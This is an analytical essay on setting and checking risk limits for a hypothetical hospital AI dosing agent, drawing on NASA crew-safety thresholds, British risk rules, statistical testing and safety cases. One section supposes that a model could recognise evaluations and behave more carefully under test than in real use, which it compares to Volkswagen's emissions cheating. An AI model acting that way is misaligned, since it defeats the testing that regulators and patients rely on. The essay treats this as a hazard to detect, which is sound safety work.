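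The manager of the commercial crew program repeatedly told GAO that the measure works best as a design tool. NASA's 2011 memo gave it a much larger role, since missing the threshold would have triggered a review of whether to end the program. The manager's view is easier to defend, because a calculated risk above the limit is a good reason to reject a design, but a figure below it is weaker evidence that the design is safe.

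### Patients are not astronauts

If NASA flew two commercial crew missions a year at a risk of 1 in 270 each, it would lose a crew about once every 135 years. At the same rate per patient stay, the dosing agent would kill or permanently disable about 370 of its 100,000 patients a year, or about one a day.

Astronauts also have more say in the risk and more ability to reduce it. They volunteer, train for years to handle emergencies, and can refuse to fly. A patient with a blood clot did not choose to need a hospital, cannot evaluate the agent, and may be unconscious when it changes a dose. A consent form would give the patient little choice if the nearest other hospital were an hour away. In some human-critical uses, the people at risk do not use the system at all. A pedestrian, for example, cannot accept or refuse the risk from an automated car.

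The benefit to weigh against the agent's risk is only the improvement it makes to patients' doses, plus whatever else the staff can do for them with the time it saves. Patients benefit more directly than astronauts, because the drug treats their own illness, but the staff would give them the drug even without the agent.

British regulators set a higher limit on risk for people who accept it than for people who have it imposed on them. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), the Health and Safety Executive set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public living near a large industrial plant. It considered a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

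The two levels resemble NASA's threshold and goal, and the duty to keep improving between them addresses the objection that engineers will stop at the limit. An astronaut who makes one trip to the station in a year, at a risk of 1 in 200, faces five times the risk Britain would tolerate for a nuclear worker. If each patient had one hospital stay a year, the British limit for the public would allow ten deaths a year from the dosing agent, compared with 370 under NASA's.

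### What to count

Suppose the agent makes 20 dosing decisions in an average stay, or two million a year. Even a limit of one death or disability per million decisions would allow two a year. The agent could also split one change of dose into several smaller ones, which would lower its rate of harm per decision without making anyone safer. Counting whole stays avoids this problem. NASA similarly counts a mission from when the crew boards until they leave the capsule after landing.

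A limit per stay still doesn't cap the total number of deaths. If the hospital group grew to a million stays a year, the same limit would allow ten times as many deaths. The limit also averages over patients who face very different risks. Two cases in 100,000 stays are 1 in 50,000, but if both came from the 5 percent of patients with failing kidneys, the risk for that group would be 1 in 2,500.

Large accidents need a separate limit, because every ward uses the same model and one faulty update could overdose many patients in a night. NASA has less need for such a limit, because a capsule accident can kill only a few astronauts. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site be considered intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.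 A limit for hospitals should also account for how long the system will be used, since a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year becomes about 1 in 100 over ten years.

### Comparison with human staff

The obvious benchmark is the performance of the people whose work the agent would take over. Britain's law on automated vehicles uses a similar one, the careful and competent human driver. For hospitals, the benchmark is hard to measure. In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Makary and Daniel, writing in the BMJ in 2016, put the number at about 250,000. These estimates cover all medical errors, not only wrong doses. Before the agent started, the hospitals would have to spend at least a year auditing the doses their own staff set, using the same rule for counting cases that they would later apply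 to the agent.

They would also have to choose which humans to compare it with. A specialist pharmacist who reviewed every dose would be a demanding standard, but few hospitals can provide one overnight. The fairest comparison is with the care patients would actually get without the agent, including any dose-checking software the hospital already uses. But matching that care on average should not be enough, because the average would not show the agent's greater potential for large accidents.

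### Limits that exist for AI

Developers of general-purpose models mostly set limits on capability instead of risk. Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have published broadly similar frameworks. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, tests new models for that ability, and plans stronger safeguards for any model that has it. The capability threshold is a proxy for risk that is easier to test than the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what else they would need.

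This proxy does not suit the dosing agent, because the danger there comes from mistakes, and a more capable model would probably make fewer of them. OpenAI's 2025 framework also sets its threshold too high for this case. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so an agent that killed 370 patients a year would not reach it.

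In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that developers first state how much risk is too much and then use that figure to help set their capability thresholds. In one example, a model may not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They would still base most decisions on capability for now, because estimates of risk are unreliable. They also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models leaves this task largely to developers, who must define and justify the levels of risk they will accept.

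The example from Koessler and colleagues measures marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it. This is a sensible way to judge a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if equally dangerous tools are already available. It can fail over a series of decisions, because each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten successive models adds 10 percent to the risk left by the one before, the total rises to 2.6 times the original level, although no single increase looks large. Competition can have the same effect. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards.

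Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue more broadly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have taken over decisions about tolerable harm that should be made democratically. They say these groups use talk of an arms race and speculative dangers to justify weaker limits than those long established for nuclear and other safety-critical systems.

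The criticism is persuasive for uses such as hospital dosing, where regulators already have standards for devices that can kill. It is less persuasive for dangers such as AI-assisted weapons development, where there is often no older rule for a developer's threshold to displace. NASA avoids part of the problem by setting the limits for Boeing and SpaceX, but it had its own interest in where to set them because it wanted the flights.

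### A limit for the dosing agent

Suppose an audit finds that doses set by staff kill or permanently disable ten patients in 100,000 stays. A health regulator, after consulting patients, could then set these limits for the agent:

- The safety threshold is 1 in 20,000 stays, or five patients a year.
- The safety goal is 1 in 100,000 stays, or one patient a year.
- No group that the hospitals can identify in advance, such as patients with failing kidneys, may face a higher risk than it did when staff set the doses.
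- The chance that a single fault kills or disables ten or more patients may not exceed 1 in 1,000 a year.

The threshold is half the staff's rate because patients cannot easily refuse the agent, and because an agent that seems equal to the staff may be worse. This threshold would exclude an agent that harmed seven patients a year, even though that is three fewer than the staff harm. The hospitals could keep some of that benefit by using the agent only to propose doses for a pharmacist to approve.

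The limit on large accidents extends the British rule for industrial sites by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of victims. An accident with a fifth as many victims is therefore tolerable at five times the frequency.

The regulator should not raise the baseline of ten patients when the hospitals adopt a new version of the model. Otherwise, each version would only have to be safe compared with the last one. The hospitals could demand stricter figures in their contract with the developer, as NASA did with Boeing and SpaceX. The hospitals should also set a separate and much looser limit for how often the agent stops and returns dosing to the staff, as NASA does for losing a mission. If stopping counted as heavily as harming a patient, the developer would have a reason to keep the agent running when it ought to stop.

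The regulator also has to decide in advance how many cases in a year would lead to suspension of the certificate. If the agent's true rate were the permitted five a year, chance alone would produce ten or more cases in about 3 percent of years, so ten would be a reasonable trigger. But an agent with twice the permitted rate would still have fewer than ten cases in about 46 percent of years. The hospitals would therefore have to investigate every case, and the certifying official should be able to suspend the agent after a single death if the cause could affect other patients.

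## How the risk is estimated and demonstrated

A limit of 1 in 20,000 stays is useful only if someone can check whether the dosing agent meets it. Engineers can calculate the risk from a system's parts and the ways they fail, or run the whole system many times and count the failures. NASA flies too rarely to estimate the risk by counting failures, so it relies mainly on calculation. AI developers rely mainly on counting, because they can run a model as often as they like but cannot break it down into components with known failure rates.

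### From an initiating event to a probability

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list accident sequences, estimate the chance of each and add up the chances. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. Each sequence begins with an initiating event, such as an engine failure. An event tree follows what happens next and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree runs backward from the failure of one safeguard to its possible causes. For example, an abort fails if the sensors miss the problem, the escape motor does not fire or the parachutes do not open.

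Suppose a launcher fails once in 100 flights and the abort system saves the crew in 90 percent of those failures. Launch failures then kill a crew once in 1,000 flights (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). Halving either failure probability halves this risk, so improving the escape system can reduce it as much as improving the rocket. The 90 percent has to be the success rate after the rocket has failed, because an escape system that works every time on a test stand may do worse beside an exploding booster.

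A full assessment repeats this for every sequence. If the return to Earth carried another 1 in 1,000 risk and the months in orbit carried a 1 in 500 risk, the mission's total risk would be about 1 in 250.

Nobody knows the inputs exactly. If the launcher's failure rate could lie anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, and the abort system's from 5 to 20 percent, the risk from launch failures could be as high as 1 in 250 or as low as 1 in 4,000. Analysts usually give each input a probability distribution, draw values from them many thousands of times, and report the spread of the results. Against a limit of 1 in 500, this vehicle would pass on its central estimate but fail at the pessimistic end, so whether it meets the limit depends on the degree of certainty required.

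In its human-rating standard, NASA requires analysts to "consider the uncertainty associated with calculated values". It describes their methods as "one basis for the comparison of design options" and does not accept a calculated value as sufficient evidence of safety, even if the analysts followed accepted protocols.

### The record of these estimates

The space shuttle shows why NASA is cautious. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, asked people at NASA how likely the shuttle was to fail. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he reported answers ranging from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman compared their estimate with the record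 of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24.

After the accident, NASA turned to formal risk assessment. A 1995 study put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 130 per flight. By the end of the program, NASA's model put it at about 1 in 90. The estimate rose even though the shuttle had improved, because the later model covered more ways to lose it.

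Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA then used that model in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) to recalculate the risk of the early flights, which they put at about 1 in 10 per flight. If that is right, the shuttle had only about an 8 percent chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident. The managers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about 10,000, and even the engineers had underestimated it by a factor of ten. Hamlin and colleagues also found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed its main causes. It fell in steps, after accidents had exposed those causes.

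Analysts can also reach different conclusions about the same design when they use different limits or inputs. In 2018, parts of NASA planned to do this with the commercial crew capsules, and GAO described two possible outcomes. The program office might find that neither company met 1 in 270, while the agency's own review, which gave credit for inspections from the station, found that both met 1 in 150. Or Boeing might meet 1 in 270 with the old model of orbital debris but fail to meet 1 in 150 with the new one, which covered a larger span of orbit and a greater range of debris sizes and accounted for the debris's density.

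SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays* (2018) reports that NASA only partly accepted GAO's recommendation to settle on one approach. NASA officials said existing documents already recorded the limits of 1 in 150, 1 in 200 and 1 in 270, and agreed that this was confusing. They said the program office had to meet 1 in 270 or ask headquarters for a waiver. That settles which limit applies, but much of the disagreement came from the inputs to the risk estimates.

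In March 2026, NASA managers declined to give a figure for the risk of Artemis II, and Wattles reported their reasons in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said he was not sure that NASA understood what such numbers "mean in reality", and that they typically involve guesswork. The Space Launch System rocket had flown only once. Honeycutt would say only that the chance of the mission not going exactly as planned was probably higher than 1 in 50, but probably lower than the 1 in 2 of the first flight. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II's Launch Around The Moon* (2026), NASA had assessed individual components, subsystems and systems, but considered the data too thin for a realistic figure for the whole vehicle.

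Honeycutt was right about the flight record, since one successful flight rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above 95 percent. But engineers developed risk assessment for machines that have rarely failed or rarely run. NASA's *Artemis Missions Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) & Reliability Assessment Overview* presents it as a way to estimate the risk of future missions, starting at the concept stage. Before Artemis I, when the rocket had not yet flown, NASA put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125. Limited data would have justified publishing a wide range. Without any figure, outsiders could not compare the risk NASA was accepting with any limit.

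### What a run of successes can prove

Another way to estimate the risk is to count failures in repeated trials. If the trials are independent and each has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

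| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time this would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 270 missions | 808 | 404 years at two missions a year |
| 1 in 20,000 hospital stays | About 60,000 | Seven months at 100,000 stays a year |
| 1 in 100,000 hospital stays | About 300,000 | Three years at 100,000 stays a year |
| One in a billion hours | About 3 billion | About 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop |

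If one mission fails, ruling out a risk of 1 in 270 would take about 1,280 missions instead of 808. Even a vehicle whose true risk was 1 in 2,700, ten times better than required, would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 808 missions.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish software failure rates near one in a billion per hour in any practical amount of time. Statistical models that extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs did not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini made the result more intuitive in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year. Someone who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it about an even chance of running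 another 1,000 hours without failure. They also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and concluded that it could not close the large gap between what testing can show and the reliability required.

### Why AI trials prove less than their number suggests

An AI developer could simulate 300,000 hospital stays for a small fraction of the cost of one launch. But the rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use, and cheap trials often meet neither condition.

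Suppose the developer has the stored records of 1,000 patients and simulates each stay 300 times. Runs on the same patient share the same illness, laboratory results and gaps in the record. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same patient. With 300 runs per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 300,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. If none failed, they would support a claimed risk of about 1 in 660 instead of 1 in 100,000. The correction is approximate for rare events, but it gives the right order of magnitude. It doesn't account for errors in the simulator, which would affect every run.

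The simulator is a serious weakness because stored records show only how patients responded to the doses they received. If the agent chooses a different dose, the simulated response is a guess. Live wards also differ from test sets in ways that look trivial, such as how nurses write their notes. *On the False Promise of AI Regulation*, a 2025 paper by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues cited in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that small changes in how a request is written made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time.

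Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that models could tell the difference, but not that they acted on it. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues listed awareness of evaluation among the reasons not to treat test scores as measures of risk.

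If the dosing agent behaved more carefully under test, a million perfect trials would put an upper limit only on its failure rate under test. Regulators met a simpler form of this problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. More laboratory tests would have repeated the same false result. Engineers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road.

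Running the agent on a live ward while staff continue to set the doses would make the test harder to recognize. The agent might still recognize the test if the patient's record showed that nurses had given a dose it had not ordered. The hospital should therefore compare the agent's orders in the trial with its orders for similar patients in the first weeks of real use, and treat an unexplained difference as a reason to stop.

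A high average can also hide rare failures. An agent that made 20 dosing decisions per stay and got 99.9 percent of them right would make at least one mistake in about 2 percent of stays, or 2,000 stays a year. Most of the mistakes would be harmless, but no one could tell from the average which ones were not.

Kelly et al. (November 2026), a group of Google researchers, measured a related gap in "Humanity's First Exam". They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had gotten wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question, these five models averaged 86 percent. The two scores would have been about equal if each model had always failed on the same few questions. The gap therefore means that models often fail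 on some tries or variants of a question but not others, and asking each question once will miss a large share of these failures. For the dosing agent, a tester should repeat every case several times with small changes in wording and count the case as passed only if every dose was safe.

### Testing one link at a time

Risk assessment offers a partial way around the huge number of trials, because engineers can break a rare accident into steps that are not rare. One accident sequence for the dosing agent might have these probabilities, all invented for illustration:

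- Someone records the wrong weight for a patient in 1 in 1,000 stays.
- The agent fails to notice and orders a dangerous dose 1 time in 5.
- The separate dose limit fails to block that dose 1 time in 10.
- The nurse fails to notice in time to prevent lasting harm 1 time in 2.

The product of these figures is 1 in 100,000 stays, or one death or disability a year. Demonstrating that directly would take about 300,000 stays. But a tester can check the agent's step with a few hundred trials by deliberately entering wrong weights, because the trials only have to show a failure rate of 1 in 5. Hospital records can supply the first figure, and drills with nurses the last.

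The list also shows where to focus effort. If the hospital improved the dose limit so that it missed only 1 dangerous dose in 100, this sequence would cause harm once in ten years, with no change to the AI.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one takes account of the failures before it. A wrong patient weight, for example, might cause the agent to order a dangerous dose and the dose limit to allow it. The list would also omit cases where the agent occasionally ordered a dangerous dose for no apparent reason, with every input correct. The hospital still needs trials of the whole system to look for such failures, but it cannot run enough of them before the first patient to rule out a rate of 1 in 20,000. If none of the first 1,000 patients under the proposed certificate came to harm, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 330. Because this evidence is so weak, a pharmacist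 has to approve every dose during that stage.

### A statistical certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl, sets out a complete two-stage proposal for certifying neural networks by sampling. The proposal separates deciding how much failure to accept from measuring failure.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and the range of disturbances the system has to withstand, *ε*. Levy and Perl's example is a camera system that brakes a car for pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and treat it as a budget to divide among sources of trouble, in this case glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Each source *i* has a weight *ωᵢ*, the share of driving time in which it occurs, and the weighted failure probabilities have to satisfy

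*ω*₁*p*₁ + *ω*₂*p*₂ + *ω*₃*p*₃ ≤ *δ*.

If glare occurred 1 percent of the time and were allotted a third of the risk budget, the system's probability of failing when glare is present could be up to about 33 in a billion.

In the second stage, the developer measures the network with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA works on one image at a time:

1. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies, none of them altered by more than *ε*.
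2. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, it applies a mathematical transformation and tests again.
4. From the fitted curve, it calculates the chance that confidence in a wrong answer would be high enough to cause an error.

gRoMA repeats this for many images of the same category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average can stray from the true value. The system passes only if the resulting upper bound is no greater than *δ*.

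The proposal has several advantages. The authority has to state its limit publicly before anyone sees the results, anyone can repeat the test, and the tester does not need access to the network's internal workings. After an update, the developer can run the same test against the same limit.

The estimate depends most on the fourth step, which is also the most questionable. RoMA can estimate a chance of one in a billion from a modest sample because it extends the fitted curve far beyond any value it has observed. On a normal curve, a result six standard deviations above the average has a probability of about one in a billion. On a similar curve with slightly heavier tails (Student's *t* with ten degrees of freedom), the same result is about 27,000 times as likely. A few hundred samples would often be too few to distinguish the two curves, because the curves differ mainly where there are no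 samples.

Levy and Perl answer that RoMA's estimates have closely matched exact calculations. On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for exact counting, RoMA was off by less than 1 percent and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test with typing errors in text, it estimated 94.44 percent when the true figure was 94.61 percent. These results are good for ordinary purposes, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a one-in-a-billion limit, so the comparison does not show that the method works at the level for which Levy and Perl propose it.

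The margin of error causes a second difficulty. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give it for their own example. With 99 percent confidence and a margin of one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and call for research into better ones. A sharper bound for trials without any failure would require about 4.6 billion images. The units also differ, because the limit is per hour of driving and the tools measure errors per image. Converting between them requires knowing how many images the system examines in an hour and how many errors in a row would make it miss a pedestrian.

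Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits. Their braking example is a proof of concept, with no measurements from a real car. The method does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside *ε*, and random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw. With language models, confidence values often fail the test for a normal distribution. The developer can then certify a narrower range of inputs, or check every possible input, which is rarely feasible.

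Regulators could adopt the first stage now for almost any AI system. The second stage is more plausible for image classifiers at looser limits, where a margin of 1 in 1,000 would take about 2.3 million samples. That stage does not fit the dosing agent, which produces a series of orders over several days instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers.

### Models of AI risk

Most work on AI risk modeling concerns dangers larger than hospital errors, such as criminals using AI to attack computer networks or make weapons. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modeling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each scenario. They treat the capability scores that developers usually publish as inputs to this calculation, not its result.

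After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues concluded that the field has no agreed state of the art, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models tells developers to use "state of the art" methods. They compare two leading proposals. In the first, which resembles NASA's approach, analysts choose representative scenarios and estimate how often each begins, how likely the attacker is to complete every step, and how much harm would follow. They first make these estimates for attacks without AI, then ask experts how a model's test scores should change each figure. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors leading into it. This handles connected factors better, but the number of probabilities grows quickly. A factor with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 of them, and few come from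 data.

Most current models avoid that problem by assuming that their estimates are independent of one another, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each. The attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 percent of the time if one underlying skill decides all five. Experts who estimate each step correctly could therefore still misjudge the overall risk by a factor of 16.

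A skeptic could say that numbers based on expert opinion, with no record of past disasters to check them against, are only guesses. Some researchers have experimented with replacing the human experts with language models, which could add the models' own blind spots to the estimate. Jackson and colleagues reply that building a risk model is useful before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes assumptions and shows which step an attacker would find hardest. This is a good reason to use risk models to choose safeguards, but a weaker reason to use the total risk estimate to decide whether a product may be sold. The manager of NASA's commercial crew program drew much the same distinction for loss-of-crew figures.

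The hospital is in a better position than analysts of AI-enabled weapons because it has years of records on dosing errors, the harm is well understood, and no adversary is looking for the weakest step. But it shares their difficulty with classical risk assessment, which requires engineers to identify in advance how a system can fail. This is hard to do for a language model, which can give a wrong answer that looks right.

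Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against particular unacceptable events. They want AI regulation to do the same, but current models are opaque, which makes such guarantees hard to provide. For the dosing agent, the guarantee can come from outside the model, because the software that blocks excessive doses can be ordinary code that engineers can inspect.

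### The safety case

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual structure. A claim is a true-or-false statement, evidence consists of test results and other established facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims break down into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reviewer can check.

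NASA's certification of commercial crew vehicles included much of this, with the loss-of-crew figure as one item among several. According to GAO, each company had to submit seven system safety assessments, including one of failure tolerance and one of human error. Each also had to identify every serious hazard, explain how it would control each one, and prove that the controls worked. Both companies had to fly with and without a crew before certification.

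A safety case for the dosing agent might rest on the following claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospitals have identified the main ways a dose can cause serious harm | Analysis by pharmacists, nurses and engineers; records of past errors | A serious error that is not on the list |
| The agent rarely turns a bad input into a dangerous order | Repeated trials with deliberate errors in weights, results and notes | Worse performance on live wards than in the trials |
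| No dose above the pharmacists' limit reaches a patient | Inspection and testing of the separate blocking software | Any such dose reaching a pump |
| The agent kills or disables fewer than 1 in 20,000 patients | Risk assessment, updated with case reviews from the wards | More cases than the limit plausibly allows |

Only the last claim contains the number from the certificate, and it depends on the other three. If reviewers find that the list of hazards is incomplete, the calculated risk is too low by an unknown amount, however carefully the analysts worked it out.

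Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A supplier may also change the model without a hospital's consent, so that the safety case no longer describes the system in use. There may be no agreed right answer to test against. Two good physicians can choose different insulin doses for the same patient, so a tester has to define a range of safe doses before deciding whether the agent made an error. Some developers argue instead that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, but the older system may never have been certified either.

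A safety case cannot replace a risk model. Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case is not meant to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is, so it can omit a danger without leaving a visible gap. They recommend using the risk model as evidence within the safety case. In one arrangement they suggest, developers build the model, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the result with a limit they set beforehand.

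The format also gives writers an incentive to argue for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry, concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had treated it largely as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. They had missed the danger that probably caused the fire, which was that fuel could reach a hot pipe. A developer whose dosing agent had a million successful simulations behind it would be tempted to make the same assumption. The certifying official should therefore have people who do not work for the developer look for the findings in the table's last column, with enough time and access to find them.

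## Redundancy, and software that cannot be proved safe

NASA limits the calculated risk to the crew, and it also requires features that protect them regardless of the calculated risk. The main one is failure tolerance, the ability to avoid a catastrophic event after a stated number of failures. Failure tolerance works well for valves and computers, which break. Software needs a separate rule, because a program can do something dangerous while running exactly as written.

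### Tolerating at least one failure

NASA requires a crewed system to tolerate at least one failure, and more if a safety analysis shows the need. The analysis also determines what kind of backup to use. NASA judges the system as a whole, so the backup for a part does not have to be a second copy of that part.

Engineers on the Constellation program had objected to the older requirement to tolerate two failures, partly because of the record of earlier launchers. According to NASA's historical review, protecting a launcher against a first failure had made it markedly more reliable, but protection against a second had added very little. Backups also add weight and complexity, which can make a spacecraft less safe. Under the 2008 rule, the designers of the Orion capsule started with tolerance of one failure and added more where the risk or the mission justified it. In the end, key high-risk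 systems, including the flight electronics, could tolerate two failures.

The rule extends to people, so one inadvertent action by an operator must not cause a catastrophic event, even if part of the system has already failed. On a hospital ward, the equivalent would be a nurse mistyping a patient's weight while the dose-checking software is down.

Some parts of a spacecraft, such as the hull, cannot have a backup. NASA exempts the primary structure, pressure vessel walls, and pressurized pipes from the redundancy requirement, provided that engineers follow approved standards and build in enough margin to compensate. For any other hazard that redundancy cannot control, a program manager who wants to save weight cannot grant an exemption alone. The Technical Authorities and the director of Johnson Space Center must agree, and the director accepts the risk on the crew's behalf.

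It is hard to say whether Starship's elevator meets the redundancy rule, because that depends on what counts as one failure. According to Spaceflight Now's report on the Inspector General's March 2026 review, SpaceX is building a robust elevator with redundant mechanisms. A second motor would satisfy the rule if only motors could fail, but it would not help if dust or a tilted lander jammed the whole elevator while the crew stood 115 feet below the cabin. Tilt is a real possibility, since slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees and NASA requires the lander to tolerate only 8. NASA's lander program lists the elevator as a top risk and is working with SpaceX on another way in.

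NASA is right to want a second route up besides the elevator. Such a route is possible, even if it is heavy and awkward, so the elevator should not qualify for an exemption. Blue Origin's crew will need only stairs, because their hatch is six feet above the ground.

Engineers can pressurize a tank until it bursts and then operate others like it well below that pressure. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how close an AI model is to giving a lethal order. If a developer asked for an exemption from the redundancy requirement on the grounds that a model, like a hull, has no spare, a certifying official would have no safety margin to approve.

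### Why emergency equipment does not count

A program may not count emergency equipment toward failure tolerance. This excludes fire extinguishers, breathing masks and systems used only for launch aborts, because they act after the disaster has begun and may not be enough. An early return that uses the spacecraft's normal systems does count, because the crew leaves before anything catastrophic happens. NASA is inconsistent about pressure suits worn during reentry, which it gives as an example of redundancy but also lists among the emergency equipment that does not count.

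The same equipment does lower the calculated probability of losing the crew, and NASA's 2003 text expressly allowed analysts to count that reduction. Without the separate rule on failure tolerance, a program could use the reduction to justify an unreliable rocket. The launcher in the earlier example failed once in 100 flights and had an abort system that worked 90 percent of the time, so the risk of losing the crew was 1 in 1,000. A launcher that failed once in ten flights would have the same risk if its abort system worked 99 percent of the time. But its crew would have to escape a failing rocket ten times as often, and if the abort system turned out to work only 90 percent of the time, their risk would be 1 in 100.

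NASA's 2005 text did not clearly rule out counting the abort system as a layer of protection. Designs for the Ares rocket had either three or four parallel sets of flight electronics, depending on whether engineers counted it. NASA ruled this out in the 2008 revision.

Hospitals have emergency equipment too. Naloxone can reverse a morphine overdose, and a glucose injection can treat an insulin overdose. The hospital could count both when it estimates how many patients the dosing agent will kill. But it should not accept a design in which one wrong number produces a lethal dose just because a nurse with naloxone is usually nearby.

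### The software clause

NASA concedes that it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior" in complex software. Engineers must still try to prevent such behavior through design and testing, but if it could cause a catastrophic event, the spacecraft must also be able to mitigate it when it occurs. Hazardous behavior includes wrong outputs, so this requirement applies even when the software has not crashed. The right mitigation depends on the phase of flight and how long the crew has before the error does harm.

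This is probably the most transferable rule in the standard. Unlike NASA's risk limits and reference missions, it needs no adjustment for a hospital. It does not depend on proving that a model is safe, which AI developers cannot do, or on understanding how the model works. It also keeps working when the model is updated, because a device that blocks lethal doses blocks them whichever version sends the order.

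The clause is vague, though. In 2003 NASA required separately developed backup software to control the vehicle's flight path during phases such as ascent and entry. According to NASA's review, it dropped that requirement after Constellation's engineers studied two vehicles. They decided that the Ares rocket did not need backup software because its flight was short and its code fairly simple. They decided that Orion did need it, on different hardware, but that it only had to get the crew through a crisis and could do less than the main software. Both decisions may have been sound, but an AI developer with the same freedom would have a commercial reason to decide that no safeguard was necessary. A regulator who adopted the clause would have to define which outputs are hazardous and have someone independent test whether the safeguard stops them.

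A stronger objection is that nobody can write such a definition for an AI agent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that no single layer of enforcement can make agents built on language models safe, because their possible failures are open-ended. The argument is convincing for an agent that can browse the web and run its own programs. But the dosing agent can only change a pump's rate, instruct a nurse or order a blood test, so the lethal doses can be listed even if nobody can list every reason it might order one. For a more open-ended agent, the first step would be to reduce the number of ways it can affect anyone.

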